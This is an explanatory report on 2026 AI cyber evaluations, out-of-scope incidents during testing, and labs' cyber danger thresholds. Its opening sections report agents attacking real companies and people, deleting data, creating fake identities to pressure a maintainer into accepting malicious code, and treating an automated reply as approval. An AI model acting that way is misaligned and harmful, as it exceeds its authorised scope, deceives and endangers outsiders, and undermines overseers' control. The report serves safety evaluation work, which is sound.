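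Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it concluded that the accounts were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By 9 September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

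The change came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model seems able to read the evidence correctly when it is not in the middle of the task.

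Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered the company, and seldom questioned this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The research model may have stopped only by luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hid what they had done. The incidents are therefore a limited form of loss of control, in which agents pursued their assigned tasks but broke into systems outside the exercise.

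### AISI's own incident

AISI had a similar incident during its own testing. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

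In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent real people messages and files, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

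AISI found no harm from the incident, but thought several attempts had nearly succeeded. It said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and ruled out several other systems, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

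### Supply-chain attacks in a simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would do the same kind of thing. To avoid another incident, AISI used language models to simulate the whole environment, including the internet (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). It gave the model a cyber evaluation with the cyber filters off and checked whether the model attacked software outside the exercise.

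GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

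GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The model might have completed fewer attacks if a human supervisor had been available to answer, because a supervisor could have said no.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

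Both sets of results may be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI modelled its test on an incident it already knew about, and a model can improve in that situation without improving in others. On 9 September, OpenAI added a statement to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AISI's test also started from known incidents, and AISI regards finding entirely new kinds of failure as an urgent unsolved problem.

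### Faulty tests or a tendency in the models?

There are good reasons to blame the tests for the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. The agents were working on hacking exercises under reduced safeguards. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude had some reason to treat a website as part of the exercise. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. When AISI reported its own incident, it knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

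The frequency also seems to depend heavily on the test. At AISI, one run in 12 involved unsanctioned actions. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs involved in its first three incidents, or about one in 23,500. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Claude may not have had internet access in many of those transcripts, but they suggest that models don't attack outsiders at every opportunity.

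Models behaved very differently in the same evaluation, and faulty tests don't explain why. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Some of the difference may have arisen because agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

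Anthropic avoided that problem by replaying the incident from one fixed point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The error in AISI's instructions doesn't fully explain the behavior either, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went beyond it.

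*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a tendency in the models. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

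Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope with about four additions, but it still attacked every time with all 16. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

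The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 attempts (12%). Järviniemi and colleagues find this concerning, and an agent that ignores such an instruction this often is clearly unsafe to leave unsupervised. But the instruction prevented most of the attacks, whereas 16 pieces of evidence about the victim had prevented none. Clear instructions might therefore have stopped much of what happened in July.

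It is also hard to explain such uneven behaviour by a tendency in the models. GPT-6 Astra made no attempts in OpenAI's test but completed attacks in more than a quarter of AISI's runs. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The reasoning did not become more common during training, though it should have if the training had been rewarding it directly.

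Nearly all the follow-up experiments were simulations, which makes them hard to interpret. In Anthropic's recreations of the incidents, its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time, whereas Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time in one of them. In the recreation of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model may also behave well because it has detected the test. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays, but its reasoning showed more awareness that researchers might be testing its alignment.

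Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has recognised the simulation. This seems reasonable, because in July models described real people and systems as simulated, and some models also claim to be in a simulation during ordinary use. The experiments can show that a model is capable of behaving this way, but they cannot reliably measure how often it would do so in the real world.

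Similar behaviour has appeared at several organisations, which makes it harder to attribute to one badly built test. A week before its own incident, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by agents. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

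The most plausible explanation is that the tests gave the agents a difficult goal and a way to reach outsiders, and some models were much more likely than others to take that route. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to do this in ordinary use, where nobody has told it to carry out a cyber attack. But penetration testers do tell agents to attack, often on networks connected to the internet, and AI companies are starting to give vetted defenders access to stronger cyber capabilities. A hospital that used such an agent to test its own network would need to be confident that the agent wouldn't break into a supplier's network to reach its goal.

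## What the tests measure and what they can show

An agent's skills limit the damage it can do if it breaks out of its test environment. AI institutes and companies measure those skills with short hacking puzzles, estimates of the longest task a model can finish, simulated networks, and searches for flaws in real software. Puzzles are easy to run, so testers can use hundreds of them. Simulated networks and real software are closer to an actual attack, but they take longer to set up and give fewer results.

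### Short hacking puzzles

A model's score on capture-the-flag puzzles is the share of attempts in which it retrieves the hidden text, or flag. AISI grades its suite of 96 short tasks by the experience a person would need, and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. The 70 consist of 18 tasks that need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten.

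In early 2024, models completed apprentice tasks just over 10% of the time. By December 2025, AISI put the figure at 50%. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

These puzzles are always designed to have a solution, whereas a real attacker can spend days on a server that has no usable flaw. They also tend to test one skill at a time, with nobody watching for intruders. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began by adapting public puzzles and, for these reasons, later built its own simulated networks.

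Another problem with public puzzles is that people post the answers online. CAISI read transcripts of models working on Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, and found that GPT-5 had looked up a solution on the internet in three cases and OpenAI's o3 had in one. A copied flag scores the same as one the model found by solving the puzzle, so a tester who looks only at the scores will overestimate the model's ability.

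Some tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. The security testing company Irregular has a set of 22 short challenges in three categories. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at two of the categories, network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85% on them, which left little room to measure improvement.

### How long a task a model can finish

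The percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how many easy ones the set contains. To get a measure that is easier to interpret on its own, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. That length is the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes, which means it would succeed at four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they were similar to AISI's.

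AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, then

horizon after t months = horizon now × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over two years, the first rate would multiply the horizon by eight and the second by about 34.

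AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models then exceeded both trends. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also completed the sixth after AISI raised its limit on how much text the model could process.

By comparison, a horizon that started at Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 and doubled every 4.7 months would have reached about 45 minutes by April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time, but even a starting horizon four times as long would have reached only about three hours. AISI doesn't know whether the two models reflect a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

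AISI's test suite can't reliably measure these models' horizon, because the horizon is the task length at which success falls to 80%, and their success hardly fell at all. AISI already limits the models to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text a few characters long), because without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and it has few timings for the longest ones. The curve also rests on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a research non-profit, applies the same method to software engineering, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The direction and rough speed therefore look solid, at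 least up to the point where the tasks ran out.

However, even a 12-hour task in this suite is a puzzle set in a self-contained system, whereas an intruder has to cross a network of machines and remember what they found on each one.

### Simulated networks

AISI built The Last Ones to test this. The model starts with access to a simulated company network of four connected sections and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and taking software apart to see how it works. AISI records both the number of completed attacks and the average number of steps completed. The average was more useful while no model could finish the attack.

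Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. In three of ten attempts, the newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

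By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release it as open-weight, succeeded in one of ten. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

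These scores depend on the number of tokens allowed as well as the model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times its limit for the short tasks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker who paid for more tokens might therefore get further than the model did in the tests. A full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

The Last Ones is also an easy target. It has no defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route through it. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

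Other organisations have found similar progress on their own test networks. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which describes a set of ranges that any researcher can run, reports that frontier models completed "a non-trivial fraction" of its tasks. Some models found flaws that the designers hadn't known about, and some altered their malicious code until it got past a machine's defences.

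### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design.

The company splits its Windows accounts and computers into three groups, one for corporate staff, one for managing the network and one for research. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The model controls one computer connected to the network and has no login for any of the three groups. It has to obtain an encoded copy of the research group's main administrator password, which an attacker can reuse to take control of the research systems. AISI told the models this goal but gave them no hints.

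AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, and Help Net Security the times and costs from the technical report:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before the model's release. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

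The models' methods impressed AISI as much as their score. They formed hypotheses about how a protected service behaved, designed experiments to check them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones failed. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. One would hope to see it in a range with no planted route, because a model can't succeed there by recognising a familiar exercise.

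AISI listed many reasons for caution, the most important being a misconfigured network router that let the models pass off their traffic as coming from inside the company. They could reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing servers. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. The mistake was in the range itself, so it presumably also helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which still failed.

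Many real attackers also start inside, because they buy access from a broker. But a broker normally sells a working login, which the Astra models didn't have, so the unintended help was in one respect smaller than what a criminal can buy.

The other limits concern the defences and the network:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system watched the network or responded to the intrusion.
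- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines lacked the latest fixes. Their software dated from before September 2026, at least two months before the test of GPT-6.2 Astra.
- The goal was narrow. The models had to obtain one credential, not steal a company's files or shut it down.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most organisations have.

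Some of these differences made the range easier than a real network, and others may have made it harder. Old equipment and careless users help intruders, and the PHP figures showed how many real systems are months behind on fixes. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the NCSC thought Zero Energy was probably better protected than many company networks. But most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins, and Zero Energy had none, so it can't show how the models would deal with them.

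### Twelve out of 12 and three out of ten

A perfect score doesn't mean that a model never fails. If its true chance of success is p and the runs are independent, then

chance of 12 successes in 12 runs = p^12

A model that succeeds 90% of the time would score 12 out of 12 in 28% of such tests, so AISI could easily have seen this score from such a model. A model that succeeds 70% of the time would get it in only about 1% of tests. The same reasoning gives a range of true success rates that fit each result reasonably well, and the table shows this range at the conventional 95% level.

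| Result | Observed rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones, 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview (first version), The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy, 11 of 11 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

A score of three out of ten could come from a model that nearly always fails or from one that succeeds most of the time. The rise from three to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could also be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time if both versions were equally good. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

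Luck is a much less likely explanation for the difference on Zero Energy. If GPT-5.6 Sol were as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance of Astra having all 12 successes and Sol all three failures would be 1 in 455, even with only three attempts by Sol.

A low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a live network, the first failure might alert the defenders, but a criminal group that doesn't need a particular victim can make each attempt on a different one.

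These calculations concern repeated attacks on the same network. The 12 runs on Zero Energy show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on that network, but they provide almost no evidence about what share of other networks it could take over, because all 12 used the same hardened network. If the router mistake or a missing Windows protection made the attack possible, the same flaw could have done so in every run. One run on each of 12 different networks would have been better evidence of that share, but AISI needed five months to build one network.

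### Finding flaws in real software

Testers can make a test less artificial by giving models real products to attack instead of systems with a planted attack route. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current products, and nobody knows in advance whether a given challenge has a solution. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
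|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models scored higher on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest score below the Elite level was on the easy ones. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and its predictions evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. The total score is therefore more informative than the score at any one level below Elite.

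GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during testing, which Irregular is reporting to the suppliers. One let an attacker with network access run commands on a server that used a popular open-source database. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a layer of the browser's protection, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary copy. A third let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

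These results are hard to dismiss as artificial because the flaws were in products that people use. But failures on this kind of test are ambiguous. When no model solves an Elite challenge, the models may not be good enough, or there may be no flaw to find.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, avoids that ambiguity by giving the model a known flaw and measuring how far it gets towards a working exploit. Its 41 flaws come from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The last stage it measures is running the attacker's own code. UK AISI and CAISI found that in July 2026 the most capable models reached this stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

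In September OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. But the model scored 39% on a new version of the test that used only flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Material about the older flaws may have been in its training data, or the newer flaws may be harder. The 39% score is more relevant to the risk of attackers exploiting a flaw soon after its fix comes out.

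CAISI combines results from tests like these into a single scale, so that it can compare models that took different tests. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, where

odds = chance of success / chance of failure

A 400-point gain on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 50% success rate to 91% and a 10% rate to 53%. CAISI used the scale to compare GLM-5.2 with American models and judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. Such a score can look more precise than it is. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, so it measures the model's skill with only one piece of software.

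### Would it work against a defended network?

Even if these scores are accurate, they may not show much about how an AI would perform against a network whose owner employs people to watch it. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had anyone watching, so an attack that worked there might fail within minutes if someone responded to it.

The best evidence for this view is in Irregular's third category of short challenges, which tests whether a model can avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%, so by this measure Astra was no better at staying hidden, although it was far better at breaking in. ARTEX also tends to set off alerts.

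But staying hidden matters less if defenders are slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than a day, while the median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for 14 days. The lack of human defenders in the tests is therefore a serious gap in the evidence about banks or military networks, which are staffed at all hours, and a smaller one for a hospital or council whose network nobody watches at night.

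Some evidence also comes from outside simulations. When AISI had frontier models look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, one found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI says that finding it cost less than £150, and that its engineers could follow the attack but would probably not have found it in a routine review. Although the model started with more than an outsider would have and nobody was trying to stop it, it put together a long attack on a system that AISI had not built as a test.

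In response to the objection, AISI says its results are a lower bound. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". A larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could all improve the results.

This is right about Zero Energy, where the models would do at least as well with more money and a better set-up. It doesn't answer the sceptic, because that lower bound doesn't apply to harder networks. Human defenders would reduce the success rate, and a skilled person directing the model would raise it. Nobody has measured either effect on Zero Energy, so nobody knows which is larger. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is the more urgent question if people continue to direct most attacks.

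The tests also differ from real use because they are run without safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still gets through. An intrusion takes many requests, though, and the company can monitor for refusals. Testing without safeguards is still sensible because it shows what a person could do after stealing the model or defeating the restrictions, and roughly what open-weight models may do some months later.

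### Tests that models solve on first use

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI said progress in 2026 had exceeded its forecasts, even though AISI had kept raising them during the year. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Stanford University that tests meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months".

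A test that every strong model passes can no longer be used to rank them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both pass Zero Energy and differ only in time and cost, and both could be barely good enough or far better than the range requires. The result was enough for AISI to support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached the company's highest danger level for cyber, but it does not show how far beyond that level they are.

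Part of the difficulty is that a good range takes five months to build. AISI estimated in February that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so if it designs a range twice as long as today's best model can manage, a new model may be able to complete it by the time it opens. AISI would have to make the range much longer, but then the first few models would all score zero, which is also uninformative, unless the range gave credit for partial progress, as The Last Ones does.

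AISI plans to isolate the parts of Zero Energy from each other more strictly and to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. That would let testers measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to spread, which the router mistake mixed up. In April, AISI also said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. A model could fail there because it lacked the skill or because the defenders caught it, so testers would need to record both how far it got and when the defenders first noticed it.

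## How AI companies set and apply cyber danger levels

AI companies use results like these to decide how carefully to handle a model. Some have written down capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger precautions. This lets a company agree on the precautions before it has a finished model that it is impatient to release.

A threshold describes what a model could do without safeguards, so a company can place a model at its top danger level and still release it if it thinks the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework does not ban the public release of models at its Critical level, and the company has released one. In December 2025, nine months before that release, Axios had misread Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release to the public.

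### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has used two levels, High and Critical, since April 2025, when it dropped Low and Medium because they had not affected its decisions. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, and it names two ways a model could do this. It rates the capability as Critical if the model meets either of two conditions.

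| Level | What the model can do | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Agents that carry out whole intrusions, and more attacks from each attacker |
| High | Automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | Flaws exploited faster than owners fix them |
| Critical | Find zero-days in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and write working exploits of "all severity levels" for them, with no person helping | The same race to fix flaws, in the best-protected software |
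| Critical | Devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal | Agents that carry out whole intrusions, against the best-protected networks |

None of these conditions mentions novices, although OpenAI defines High for biology by how much a model helps them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework restates the two cyber levels as Tiers 2 and 3 for legal purposes. It comes closer to covering novices by adding that a Tier 2 model gives substantial uplift to small organisations. The omission may not matter much in practice, because a model that can automate a whole attack can do so for a novice too. But a model that only coached novices through attacks beyond their ability might not reach High.

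Before releasing a model rated High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse. It must also protect the model from theft and, before using it widely inside the company, guard against the model acting on its own. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would be sufficient. It had not specified them in April 2025, but expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

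### Who decides

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, considers the results along with other evidence and can ask for a deeper investigation. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which a board committee can reverse.

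Some tests can show that a model is below a threshold but can't show that it is above it. A model that can't solve a simple hacking puzzle can't take over a hardened network, but a model that solves the puzzle may or may not be able to. As models begin to pass every easy test, the company can no longer use those tests as evidence that the models are safe, though passing them doesn't prove that the models are dangerous. OpenAI has treated a model as above the threshold when it can't rule out that it is.

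OpenAI has also kept the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, remain stricter than the other developer and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The argument is that restrictions prevent less harm once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. Open-weight models could give them that capability fairly soon. In July, AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If that lag holds, one would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, although AISI warned against using its results to predict this.

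### Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

Other companies define their levels differently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a single cyber level, which a model reached if it gave attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This definition covers help for novices more naturally than OpenAI's does, but it requires Google to estimate harm, which no hacking test measures directly. Google therefore also set lower alert scores, which prompt a closer look before a model reaches the level.

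Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as of February 2025, started from three cyber outcomes that Meta wanted to prevent. Two resemble OpenAI's conditions. They are the automated takeover of a company network protected to best-practice standards, and the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them. The third was widespread economic damage from scams, which OpenAI's cyber levels don't cover. Meta committed not to release a model that gave significant help towards one of these outcomes, and to stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" it, unless it could reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" considerably narrows the commitment to stop development, since the second company to build such a model could argue that the first had already made the outcome possible.

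The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for weapons and for AI research, but not for cyber capability. They listed cyber operations as a subject to investigate, on the grounds that neither the right threshold nor the right safeguards were clear yet. That is a fair reason, since OpenAI's definitions leave much open to argument. But without a stated threshold, outsiders had no standard to hold Anthropic to on cyber capability.

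### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI gave its first public warning in December 2025, when it told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. Fouad Matin of OpenAI said the main reason was that models could now work for much longer without help, which makes brute-force attacks possible. He added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily", so the warning mostly concerned organisations with weak defences. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, similarly advised companies to get the basics right first.

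The first High model, GPT-5.3-Codex, followed on 5 February 2026. OpenAI said it "treated" the model as High, which fits its practice of assuming the higher level when in doubt. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*, the company announced a trial of special access for security professionals at the same time.

By August OpenAI was in the same position with the next level up, Critical. Over a few days, internal tests of Astra, an unreleased model, gave much better results than OpenAI had seen before. On the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Its best model until then, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High, the level below.

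On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical definition, and it released the model two days later. The declaration came just under seven months after the first High model, and 25 days after OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability.

### How well the evidence fits

The best evidence for the first Critical condition, on zero-days, comes from two long tests in the OpenAI system card. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents (extra AI agents that could work on parts of the job). Human experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

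In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack could run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a malicious file. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

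These results satisfy most of the definition. The exploits worked, the flaws were new and serious, and nobody told the model how to find them. It is less clear that the results satisfy the word "many", because OpenAI describes only two such tests and doesn't say whether the model failed on other targets. Even if there were no other targets, two successes in two attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 16% on comparable software, using the same 95% method as for the simulated networks. It is also debatable whether a browser counts as a "critical system" in the way that a power company's controls do.

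OpenAI also used an internal set of 22 challenges, nearly all involving zero-days in software like that used in its own systems. Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra also found two zero-days while working on 20 recent flaws in the same part of Chrome that ExploitBench covers. Its perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence because it may have remembered some of the answers. On one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different old flaw and used that instead.

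Irregular, which tested Astra on current commercial products, reached a more cautious conclusion, which OpenAI includes in its own system card. Irregular thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The conclusions may differ because the two companies defined "hardened" differently, or because OpenAI let the model work for longer. Neither publishes enough about its targets for an outsider to tell.

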